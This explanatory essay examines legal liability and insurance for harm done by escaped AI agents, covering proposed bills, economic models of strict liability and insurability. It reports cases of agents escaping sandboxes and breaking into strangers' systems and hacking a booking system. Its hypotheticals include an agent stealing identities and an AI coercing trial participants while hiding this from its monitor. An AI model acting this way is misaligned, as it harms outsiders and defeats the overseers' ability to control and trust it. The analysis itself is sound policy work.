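In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch argues that people harmed by an agent they never chose to deal with should have a claim against both its developer and its deployer. Herbosch leans towards strict liability for developers but thinks it is too inflexible for deployers. A deployer's duty of care should instead rise with its understanding of the agent and, in simple cases, come close to strict liability. This would encourage developers to tell deployers about an agent's weaknesses, because well-informed deployers would bear more of the responsibility. It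 would also tempt developers to warn about everything, so courts would have to decide whether a warning gave the deployer useful information.

Lior similarly told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting and deploying the labs' models may deserve a share when their own choices contribute to the harm.

### Suing both and dividing the bill

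Under joint and several liability, a third party harmed by an agent can collect the full damages from either the developer or the deployer. Whichever one pays can then sue the other for its share, which is called contribution. Suppose an agent escapes from a food distributor's account and spoils $2 million of vaccines in another company's warehouse. A jury assigns 70% of the responsibility to the developer and 30% to the distributor. The warehouse owner can collect the full $2 million from the developer, which can then claim $600,000 from the distributor.

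If the distributor is bankrupt, joint liability requires the developer to pay the distributor's $600,000 share as well. Many American states have limited joint liability, and where each defendant owes only its own share, the warehouse owner would bear that loss instead.

The developer and the distributor can also agree in advance who will bear the loss. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Weil calls this the easy case because contracts connect everyone from the developer of a closed model to its end user. The law can therefore set a default, such as joint liability, and let the companies bargain over who carries the risk. But a customer's promise to reimburse the developer does not bind an injured third party, who can still sue either the developer or the customer.

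Bargaining between developers and deployers may be one-sided. The Future of Life Institute claims in its model bill on catastrophic harm that frontier developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to companies with limited ability to test the models. The bill would void any clause that makes another company reimburse a developer for liability under the bill. It would also exempt independent deployers from its strict liability, though a careless one could still face a negligence claim. If several developers contributed to a model, such as one that trained the original and another that enhanced it, the bill would make them jointly liable, with each contributing according to how far it had caused the harm.

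Voiding those clauses would prevent some sensible bargains. For example, a bank that insists on giving an agent unusual freedom may be the right party to bear the risk, in return for a lower price.

### Rhode Island's attempt to name the payer

Rhode Island legislators have considered a rule that makes the developer pay when nobody further down the chain is to blame. Weil, who helped design the Senate version, gives an example in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). A user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides that the easiest way is to steal identities through phishing emails, then hides what it has done. The user could not have discovered this by taking reasonable care, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Weil thinks the model developer should pay in such cases.

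Under the House version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), a developer is strictly liable for an injury to someone who was not using the model if two conditions hold:

- The model caused the injury by doing something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it.
- Neither the user nor any intermediary that modified the model intended this conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

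The bill covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million to train, along with copies and modified versions of them. If a tort requires a particular state of mind, the court presumes the model had it whenever a human acting the same way would have. The developer can try to rebut this presumption, but not by arguing that AI systems have no mental states. The presumption would have been useful to LASST in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

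Developers have two defences. The first applies if the model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. The second applies if the model performed worse than the user expected, without doing anything that would be wrongful in a human. Neither is likely to help a developer whose agent knowingly hacked a stranger.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) removed the size thresholds and extended protection to users. It also made the two defences absolute, so that they defeat claims under existing law. A careless developer could avoid a negligence claim by proving that its model had done as well as a careful human, so some victims would be worse off than without the bill.

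No version of the bill is known to have got past a committee. A committee recommended holding the 2025 House bill for further study (FastDemocracy, *HB 5224*, 2025), and BillTrack50 lists the Senate version as dead in June of that year (*RI S0358*, 2025). The last action listed for the 2026 bill is a similar recommendation in March (BillTrack50, 2026). In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores introduced a near-copy of the 2025 bill, the *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (New York State Assembly, 2025), which was in committee in January 2026 (BillTrack50, 2025).

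### Five escapes and who would pay

The table shows who would probably pay in five cases if the developer is liable, if whoever runs the agent is liable, if both are jointly liable, and under Rhode Island's 2025 House bill. In each case, the stranger has suffered a kind of loss that the law covers.

| Case | Developer liable | Deployer liable | Both liable | Rhode Island's 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
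| Escape from a developer's own test | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, unless it could have anticipated the escape |
| Escape from a customer's account | Developer | Customer | Either, then contribution | Developer, unless the customer could have anticipated the escape |
| Open-weight model that a stranger modified for hacking | Original developer | The stranger, if anyone can find them | Original developer, in practice | No strict liability, because the stranger intended the harm |
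| Weights that a criminal stole and used for hacking | Developer | The criminal, if anyone can find them | Developer, in practice | No strict liability, because the criminal intended the harm |
| Consumer's agent that hacks a booking system | Developer | Consumer | Developer, in practice | Developer, unless the consumer could have anticipated the hacking |

The 2025 bill works badly when an agent escapes during the developer's own test. The developer is then also the user, and it is strictly liable only if the user could not reasonably have anticipated what the agent did. The careful developer in the original warehouse example knew there was a 2% chance of an escape each year, so it could argue that it had anticipated one. If that argument succeeded, the warehouse owner, who can't prove negligence, would get nothing. A court might avoid this result by reading "user" to mean somebody other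 than the developer. The 2026 bill is better worded because the developer's strict liability depends on whether the user was negligent. A careful developer would therefore pay, and a careless one could face an ordinary negligence claim.

The Rhode Island approach has another weakness when an agent escapes from a customer's account. If the food distributor ignored repeated alarms, it could have anticipated the harm, so the developer is no longer strictly liable. The distributor is liable for negligence but may be unable to pay, in which case the warehouse owner would have been better off if the distributor had been blameless. Joint liability avoids this problem because the developer remains liable even when the distributor was careless.

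If a criminal steals the weights, the developer should clearly pay under the cheapest-cost-avoider test. The threat of a lawsuit won't deter the thief, and the victim can't protect the weights, but the developer can make them harder to steal. The Rhode Island bills would still make the victim prove that the developer's security was careless, much as the *Rylands* defence for acts of a stranger does. The Future of Life Institute's bill has no exception for theft, but it covers only catastrophes.

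Liability is harder to assign when someone else has modified an open-weight model. Weil would have courts look for the step that made the world more dangerous. If that person removed the model's safeguards in an afternoon with standard tools, most of the danger probably came from the original model, whereas months spent training a harmless model to attack hospitals would make the modification the main source. The original developer could also argue that its release added little risk because equally capable models were already free to download.

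In the booking case, reported by Axios, an Australian asked an agent to get them into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. The consumer chose the task but may have had no idea how the agent would carry it out, so the developer is probably the cheapest cost avoider. That would change if the agent had explained its plan and the consumer had approved it. Another company may have built the agent on the developer's model. Weil thinks ordinary negligence is adequate for such companies, because most of them are doing normal software development. The bumped customer might not recover anything, because missing a fitness class causes little or no injury.

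Each case may soon involve more companies. Srinivasan (2026) warns that liability rules assume a single agent, while a main agent can now split a request among specialist agents that other companies built. If a specialist agent hacked the booking system, each company could say that another had chosen the method. Gabison and Xian suggest that a person who carelessly picks an unsuitable agent could be liable for negligent selection. Once that agent picks other agents, the claim would more likely be for negligent supervision.

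### Whether liability would end open-weight release

Strict liability for everything people do with a published model could make publishing too risky. TechNet (2026) made this objection to the second Rhode Island bill, pointing out that a developer could be liable for a use it did not know about and could not stop.

Weil replies that if AI is as valuable as its supporters expect, developers will still have strong reasons to invest after paying for the harm. This argument is convincing for a company that sells access to its model but, as Weil recognises, less convincing for one that gives its model away. Suppose publishing a model earns its developer $20 million from related services, benefits other people by $500 million and causes $100 million of expected harm. Publication would leave society $420 million better off, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $80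 million, so it would keep the weights private.

When people misuse a model, Weil would impose strict liability only if the risks to outsiders exceed the benefits that the developer can't capture. A judge would have to estimate both, which is harder than deciding whether the developer missed a precaution. Herbosch suggests that insurance schemes or public subsidies could cover part of the harm when the public receives much of the benefit, which seems fairer than leaving the victim with the whole loss.

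Legislatures can also limit the developer's liability, as the Future of Life Institute's bill does with its five-year cut-off. The 2025 Rhode Island bill excludes models that cost less than $100 million to train, and it does not make the developer strictly liable when someone deliberately uses a model to do harm.

A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes that whoever runs a model should be liable without fault, even if another company trained it. If Google ran Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware, Google would be liable. This rule would spare open-weight developers liability for models that others run, while still covering businesses that use those models. But it would reward developers for giving up control, since they could avoid liability by publishing a model instead of running it themselves. Nobody would be liable for a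 self-propagating copy that no person or company is running.

### Other bills and federal pre-emption

Several other bills would use product liability instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) would let claimants sue developers over defective designs and poor warnings. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the product or caused the harm by deliberately misusing it. The Maryland General Assembly's *Civil Actions* (2026) would sometimes let a claimant sue the deployer in place of the developer. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that senators introduced in 2025, counts a developer using its own system as a deployer, according to Congress.wiki.

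Another Illinois proposal, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would instead limit developers' liability. A frontier developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. PPC Land reported that OpenAI supported the bill, which faced a committee deadline in April 2026.

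Congress could pre-empt, or override, state laws on the subject. In 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Center for American Progress. That December, an attempt to add pre-emption to a defence bill seemed to have failed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The White House renewed the effort in March 2026, asking Congress to pre-empt state laws on AI developers' liability in particular, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026).

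Three months later, two members of Congress released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a three-year pre-emption clause, and Roll Call (2026) reports that the clause would not apply to state laws on the use or deployment of models. If courts treated a liability statute like Rhode Island's as a law on developing models, states could not use it against developers but could still make deployers pay. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but thought it would do more harm than good because its pre-emption was so sweeping.

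### What each party actually controls

According to the findings in the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), another model bill, frontier developers have practically exclusive access to a model's design choices, training data, test results and control mechanisms. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) told legislators that the original developer has "little to no visibility or control" over how a deployer uses its model. It thinks deployers are often better placed to monitor an agent and manage its risks. Both groups were lobbying, and neither side's claims about control hold for every kind of model.

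The coalition's claim is accurate for open-weight models, but much less so for a model that runs on its developer's own machines. OpenAI is confident that its public guardrails would have caught the July attack, which suggests that it can see much of what customers' agents do. Developers have a harder time knowing whether a customer has authorised an agent to enter a particular system, or which other systems the agent's passwords would open.

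The break-ins by Anthropic's models are evidence for both sides. Network settings caused them, and getting those settings right is the kind of precaution a deployer controls. But the newest model stopped where an older one carried on, which suggests that a developer can reduce the harm through training even when the deployer makes a mistake.

Six break-ins are too few to show which kind of control matters more. Researchers could test this by running the same model with different permissions and monitoring, then different models in the same set-up, and comparing how often the agents escape. They would also need to know what each precaution costs and how quickly each party can stop an agent. If tighter permissions prevented most escapes at little cost, whichever model was running, deployers should bear more of the loss. Developers should bear most of it if the escape rate depended mainly on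 the model, because deployers can't retrain a model they rent.

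## Whether strict liability would prevent escapes

Compensation only shifts a loss that has already happened, whichever company pays. A liability rule does more good if it also leads companies to prevent more escapes. The standard economic model favours strict liability for a dangerous activity when the company running it can pay for the harm it causes. The case for strict liability is less clear when a disaster could cost more than the company is worth, or when the activity also benefits third parties.

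### How carefully and how often

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, introduced the model in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) and restated it in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). The model separates how carefully a company does something from how much of it the company does.

Suppose a company spends x on care each time it does something risky, and that care lowers the probability p(x) of an accident costing h. The best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h. Under strict liability the company chooses that level because it pays for both the care and the accidents. Under negligence it chooses the same level if courts require it, because a company that takes the required care pays nothing for accidents.

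Strict liability and negligence differ in how often they lead a company to do a risky activity. Suppose doing it z times brings a benefit of b(z), and each time requires spending x on care and has a probability p(x) of causing harm h. The best z for society maximises b(z) − z(x + p(x)h), which is also the company's profit under strict liability. Under negligence, a company that takes enough care doesn't pay for the harm, so it maximises b(z) − zx and does the activity too often.

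Suppose a developer can run up to four series of hacking tests a year, worth $1 million, $600,000, $300,000 and $100,000 to it. Each series needs $200,000 of precautions and still leaves a 1% chance of an escape that does $20 million of damage, or $200,000 of expected harm. Under negligence, a careful developer pays only for the precautions, so it runs three series. Under strict liability, it also pays for the harm, so each series costs it $400,000 on average and it runs two. Dropping the third series makes sense because it is worth $300,000 but costs $400,000 once the harm to strangers is included.

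Strict liability can also make firms more careful, because under negligence a court can only demand precautions that a claimant can identify. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. Under negligence, the firm might keep the crane, knowing that nobody could easily prove the need for a newer one. If the firm has to pay for every crane accident, it has a reason to replace the crane. An AI developer makes many similar choices, such as how closely its staff read an agent's transcripts.

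Weil (2024) adds in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that only strict liability rewards developers for inventing new safety methods, since reasonable care requires only established ones. This matters for containing agents because few established methods exist. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. A developer that had to pay for every such escape would save money by developing better ways to find such flaws before its agents do.

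Potential victims also affect the risk. Strict liability usually allows a defence that the victim was careless, which keeps victims careful but gives them little reason to limit their exposure. Shavell concludes that strict liability is better when limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's. That seems to be the case for escapes, because a developer can run fewer tests, while a hosting company can hardly go offline to avoid other people's agents.

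The model assumes that courts would award damages equal to the harm, but under existing law they often would not. If liability covered only physical damage, and nine-tenths of the harm from a typical escape were lost business and clean-up costs, a developer would choose its precautions as if escapes did a tenth of the harm they do. Making developers pay for those losses might therefore prevent more escapes than replacing negligence with strict liability.

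### Whether going ahead can be careless

Weil applies the part of the model about activity levels to AI, because a negligence court would not normally ask whether a company should have built a dangerous system at all. Ramakrishnan replies that going ahead can itself be negligent, as in *Lance v. Wyeth*, and that the line between care and activity depends partly on how a decision is described. Releasing a model that might do something terrible could be described as too much activity or as too little care, and he finds the second description more natural.

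Courts do not question some activities, such as unnecessary driving. Ramakrishnan attributes this to social norms, which tolerate driving for pleasure but do not accept unpredictability as an excuse for releasing a dangerous system. Jurors also hear nothing about activity levels and are usually told to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

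His argument is convincing for a single large decision, such as releasing a model or starting a test with the safeguards off, but less so for decisions about quantity. A jury could decide whether OpenAI should have gone ahead with its July test, which ran tens of thousands of agents, but it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that OpenAI should have stopped at 10,000. In the example of the four test series, a court would have to know that the third was worth only $300,000, which only the developer knows.

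### When the harm is larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof if a court could award more in damages than its assets and insurance can cover. Ramakrishnan thinks this is a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability for the worst AI disasters, and gives an example in which a catastrophe would do $200 billion of harm and the developer has $5 billion in assets. The table shows the developer's expected cost under strict liability, which is its safety spending plus the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by what it would have to pay.

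| Safety spending | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost with $5 billion in assets | Expected cost if able to pay in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

A developer that could pay for all the harm it caused would spend $200 million on safety, while a developer with only $5 billion would spend $10 million. If the second developer spent $50 million instead, the extra $40 million would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. But it would save the developer only $25 million, because the victims bear any harm above $5 billion.

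If the rule is negligence and courts require the $50 million level, a developer that complies spends $50 million and owes nothing after a catastrophe, while one that stays at $10 million still has an expected cost of $60 million. Complying is cheaper, so the negligence rule halves the risk.

But if courts require the $200 million level, ignoring the standard still costs only $60 million, so the developer goes back to spending $10 million. On Ramakrishnan's own figures, then, negligence gives the developer far too weak an incentive to adopt the highest level, although he writes that it gives a significant incentive to adopt either of the higher levels.

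This is awkward for his argument, because the Learned Hand formula would require the developer to spend $200 million. The last $150 million prevents $800 million of expected harm. A court that applied the formula correctly would make this developer no safer than strict liability would, and a more lenient court would get better results.

Real developers can't be sure what a jury will require. If the developer in this example were certain to lose in court after spending only $10 million, spending $50 million would still be worthwhile as long as the chance of a jury finding it careless at that level was below 40%. That uncertainty may make negligence law more effective, but it does not make spending $200 million worthwhile.

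The developer's size matters at least as much as the liability rule. With the same risks and costs, strict liability would lead a developer worth more than $8 billion to spend $50 million, and one worth more than $37.5 billion to spend $200 million. A negligence rule with a $200 million standard would lead any developer worth more than $30 billion to spend the full amount. Google and Meta are worth far more than that, so the objection applies to them only for even larger disasters, but it applies to a small company running an open-weight model for much smaller ones.

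Ramakrishnan also worries that strict liability may not limit the size of a disaster. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, or release it more profitably with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, an in-house lawyer could at least argue that extra precautions might spare the company from liability. A company that has already caused ruinous harm and is awaiting judgment may even take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

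These problems do not arise for most escapes that have happened or seem likely soon. A large developer could easily pay for spoiled vaccines worth $2 million, or for Hugging Face's clean-up. (Compulsory insurance could raise the amount a smaller one can pay, if insurers will sell it.)

### Punitive damages for near misses

A catastrophe could cause more harm than a developer could pay for, so Weil would make developers pay before one happens. Courts could add punitive damages to the compensation in smaller cases that might easily have been much worse.

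In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it tricks and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its operators and the AI system monitoring it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury also decides that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. That risk amounts to $2 billion of expected harm, so each participant receives another $20 million.

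A $2 billion award makes developers pay for the whole risk only if every such deployment ends in a lawsuit like this. If one in ten does, they pay an average of $200 million per deployment for creating a $2 billion risk. Weil told AXRP that courts should spread the liability for the uninsurable risk across the cases they can compensate, which would mean an award of $20 billion here.

An award that large would bankrupt the developer in Ramakrishnan's example. At the $10 million level of safety, the developer creates $2 billion of expected harm. An award limited to its $5 billion in assets could make the developer pay for that risk only if it expected at least a 40% chance of a near miss.

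Weil concedes that the plan works poorly if such warning shots are unlikely. Companies might also prevent the warning shots without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil therefore suggested in an online discussion that the formula should give heavy weight to how much precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. An escape through a sandbox flaw should meet this criterion well, because a stronger sandbox would also help contain a more dangerous agent.

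Punitive damages face serious legal obstacles. American courts award them only for malice or recklessness, which a careful developer has not shown. The Constitution also limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards would be valid if their ratio to compensation exceeded single digits. The ratio in the clinical trial example is 200 to 1. Weil thinks state courts could relax the recklessness requirement but would prefer legislation, because liability changes a company's behaviour only if the company expects it.

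A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened. If it settled on 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators must make similar estimates, at least implicitly, and that a jury is better placed because it has seen how the system failed. In the AXRP interview, Weil added that juries need only be roughly right, as long as they are not biased in one direction.

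Juries' overestimates and underestimates of risk cancel out only if the company can pay whatever the jury awards. If a jury overestimates the risk and awards $20 billion against a company with $5 billion, the company pays only $5 billion. If a jury underestimates the risk, the company saves the full difference. Small developers would therefore pay too little on average, even if juries were unbiased.

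### Benefits that nobody pays the developer for

Benefits to people who never pay the developer can make strict liability too costly for developers of open-weight models, and they also matter for AI that companies sell. Ramakrishnan considers them a powerful objection to strict liability for any general-purpose AI, which is likely to benefit many such people.

Strict liability can do more harm than keeping a few models from being released. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used its chatbot's advice on safe doses of a medicine to harm themselves, it would train the chatbot to refuse such questions too often. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably already driven some useful vaccines off the market, and cites research that attributes the vaccine business's revival to a law shielding manufacturers from liability.

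An old reply appears in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English case about a traction engine whose sparks set fire to a haystack. The judge said that if a machine does not earn enough to pay for its damage, it "is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". Shavell and Weil prefer to make the company pay for the harm while the government separately subsidises the benefits. Weil notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on AI subsidies, and describes excusing developers from paying for part of the harm as "a poorly targeted implicit subsidy".

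Ramakrishnan answers that even a large general subsidy would not change how a chatbot handles the question about medicine. The developer would receive the subsidy whether or not the chatbot answered, but would still pay if the answer led to harm. Only a payment specifically for answering would help, and he doubts that any agency could run such a scheme for so many uses.

His answer is strong for chatbots but weaker for escapes, because strangers gain nothing when an agent breaks into their computers, and a better sandbox does not make a chatbot less helpful. Testing is the main exception, because governments and software companies can learn about coming risks from the results. Suppose the third test series in the earlier example also gave outsiders $250,000 worth of information. It would then be worth $550,000 and cost $400,000, but a strictly liable developer would still cancel it. A grant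 of a little over $100,000 would make it worthwhile for the developer. A government could offer such a subsidy, since it can specify the test it wants and ask for the results.

### Effects on testing, logging and disclosure

Liability can make a company reluctant to find out what its products do. A record of a dangerous test result may help a claimant prove that the company caused the harm or knew about the danger, and proof that it knew can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI than for cars or chemicals, because regulators can demand tests and reports from the makers of those products.

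Under negligence, a developer has reasons both to test and to avoid testing. Failing to test may itself be careless, but a bad result makes it harder to deny knowing about the risk. Under strict liability, the developer owes compensation whatever it knew, and a test that reveals a cheap fix saves it money. Strict liability may therefore encourage testing slightly more, as long as the test itself is unlikely to cause an escape.

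Negligence gives developers more reason to keep logs than strict liability does. A developer can use its logs to show that it was careful, which is a defence under negligence but not under strict liability. Under strict liability, logs help the developer in court mainly when they show that somebody else's agent caused the damage. Ramakrishnan similarly argues that a victim of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used if the developer published the weights than if it ran the model itself and kept records. Both rules therefore reward publishing the weights, which is the riskier kind of release, but under negligence a jury might hold that choice against the developer.

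Strict liability can also discourage a careful developer from admitting that its agent caused harm. Suppose an agent does $2 million of damage to a company that has a 20% chance of tracing the attack without the developer's help. A strictly liable developer expects to pay $400,000 if it keeps quiet and $2 million if it admits responsibility. Under negligence, a developer that can prove it was careful loses little by coming forward, while a careless one has the same reason to keep quiet as under strict liability.

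The temptation is realistic, because neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach about its models' break-ins had noticed them. But Anthropic searched its records and told them anyway, so developers don't always give in to the temptation.

Legislators could make it less profitable for developers to conceal escapes. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose the harm they cause. In the example, concealing an escape stops being profitable once the award for doing so exceeds $10 million, five times the harm. He also suggests penalties for developers that do not hire independent investigators, and personal liability for their directors after a catastrophe.

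Even so, he doubts that any such reform would be enough, and wants government officials or independent experts to have legal power to check developers before anything goes wrong. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging.

### Evidence from other industries

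Research on cars is mixed on whether liability prevents accidents. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) compared American states between 1970 and 1998, when many passed no-fault laws that reduced drivers' liability for accidents. It estimated that these laws increased traffic deaths by about 6%. A RAND study, *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents in the United States* (Loughran, 2001), found no such effect. Both studies compared more liability with less, so neither shows whether strict liability prevents more accidents than negligence.

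The evidence on insolvency is more worrying. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) compared the growth of small firms in more and less hazardous American industries. It estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. AI developers could try to avoid liability in the same way, by giving their riskiest tests to a subsidiary with few assets. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied a Texas requirement that made it harder for oil and gas producers to avoid liability through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved, and much of their production moved to larger companies with better records.

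Ramakrishnan relies partly on a study of fraud to argue that bad publicity may deter companies more than damages do, but fraud often hurts a company's own customers. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), by Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, found that companies which broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so harm to their reputations added little to the loss. Escapes are more like pollution than fraud, because they mostly hurt strangers. Weil points out that strangers, unlike unhappy users, can't put pressure on a company by switching to a competitor.

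A direct study would compare developers before and after a strict liability law, ideally alongside similar developers that the law did not cover. This would be difficult because there are very few leading developers, and they can move their AI testing to other jurisdictions. Counting the escapes that companies announce would also be misleading, since strict liability might make them announce fewer. Independent investigators with access to the logs would have to count escapes per million test runs and record how many of those runs used weakened safeguards.

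If Shavell's model is right, developers covered by the law would run fewer dangerous tests or move them to isolated networks, and would pay for precautions that no court had required. The investigators would then find fewer escapes. If Ramakrishnan's worries are justified, companies would report fewer escapes, but the investigators would keep finding as many as before.

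## Whether the risk can be insured

A developer with only $5 billion can pay for a larger disaster if an insurer covers the rest. Insurance could also turn an unpredictable bill into a yearly premium, which would make strict liability easier for a careful company to bear. Both benefits depend on insurers selling enough cover at a price companies will pay.

Liability insurance pays when someone else has a valid claim against the policyholder, so the developer or deployer of an agent would buy it. A potential victim, such as the owner of the vaccine warehouse, would buy first-party insurance, which pays for the policyholder's own losses.

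### What makes a risk insurable

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses conditions for insurability that go back to a 1982 work by Berliner. Losses should be accidental and mostly independent. The insurer should be able to estimate how likely and how large they are, and the largest possible loss should be limited. The premium has to suit both the insurer and the policyholder. The policyholder shouldn't be able to cause the loss deliberately or stop taking care once insured, a problem called moral hazard.

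Most escapes, including OpenAI's in July, are accidental from the policyholder's point of view. Deliberate misuse of a stolen model is harder to insure, because the premium a developer pays has no effect on criminals.

Estimating the risk is difficult because insurers normally set prices from past claims, and escapes have produced hardly any. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, add that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles roughly every four months, so even last year's claims would describe much weaker agents. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this market growing.)

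An index by Trout and colleagues suggests that AI incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. A fivefold rise in the average loss would cancel out that drop, and Trout and colleagues think the worst losses are growing. They warn that the data are noisy and mix very different kinds of incident.

Insurers have insured new technologies with little data before. Early nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran. A later study found their estimate roughly right, unlike a government estimate of 1 in 20,000 from the same period. But those insurers sent engineers to inspect the plants, and reactors changed far more slowly than AI models do.

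### When one flaw hits every customer

Suppose 1,000 businesses run agents, and each has a 1% chance a year of an escape that costs $1 million. An insurer that covers all of them should expect to pay $10 million a year. How much that total varies depends on whether the escapes are independent.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, they average $10 million a year, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far a typical year strays from the average) of $1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $3 million. An insurer with $20 million could pay every claim in more than 99.8% of years. But if all the businesses rent the same model and the only danger is a flaw that would affect them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

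The insurer needs investors to put up whatever the premiums don't cover. In the table, the investors want an extra 5% a year for risking their money, and the insurer has no other costs.

| | Independent escapes | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims a year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | About $3 million | About $100 million |
| Money the insurer needs | $20 million | $1 billion |
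| Yearly premium per business | About $10,500 | About $57,000 |

Each business has an expected loss of $10,000 in both cases, but with a shared flaw, cover would cost nearly six times that, and many businesses would go without it. Insuring more businesses wouldn't solve this problem. Increasing the number to 10,000 reduces the standard deviation from 31% of expected claims to 10% if the losses are independent, but with a shared flaw it stays at about ten times expected claims.

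Real portfolios lie between these extremes, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supply the models for more than 80% of business use, according to Trout and colleagues. They point out that each company offers several models with different weaknesses, and that most software makers keep another supplier's model ready as a backup. A backup helps during an outage but does little about an agent that has already broken into somebody's computers.

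Leung and colleagues consider this dependence on a few models the only really new obstacle to insuring AI. Contractors can also be a shared source of loss. Mistakes involving one contractor, Irregular, led to both Anthropic's and Meta's break-ins, so an insurer covering both developers would have spread its risk less than it thought.

Victims' losses can also be correlated. A self-propagating agent could damage thousands of companies in a week, and their insurers would all receive claims at once, even if the companies had never used AI.

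### The largest loss and the temptation to take less care

An insurer can cap its own loss with a policy limit, but somebody still has to bear the harm above it. Trout and colleagues think catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed what they can pay. They expect almost no private cover above about $50 billion.

Even a policy limit can be uncertain, because many policies set it per event. Insurers and the owners of the World Trade Center fought over whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and entered accounts on four other services. Under a policy that paid up to $10 million per event, OpenAI could claim at most $10 million if a court treated the escape as one event, or $50 million if it treated the five intrusions as separate events.

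Moral hazard is a more familiar problem. A developer whose insurer pays for every escape saves money by building a better sandbox only if doing so lowers its premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the usual remedies: the insurer can leave part of each loss with the policyholder, charge riskier customers more, monitor them, or refuse to cover or pay those who break its safety conditions. These remedies work only if the insurer can judge how good a sandbox is.

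An escape from one customer's badly configured account looks insurable once insurers have some experience with such losses. A flaw in a popular model, or an agent that spreads by itself, fails two tests of insurability, because the losses would not be independent of each other and the maximum loss would be too large for insurers to bear.

### AI exclusions in general liability policies

General liability insurance is the standard policy that pays when a business injures somebody or damages their property. The rules on wild animals and abnormally dangerous activities are mostly limited to the same kinds of harm, so a company held liable under them would normally claim on this policy first. Since January 2026, insurers have had a ready-made way to exclude AI from its coverage.

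The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers. Verisk described its three optional AI exclusions in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to injury and damage under product policies.

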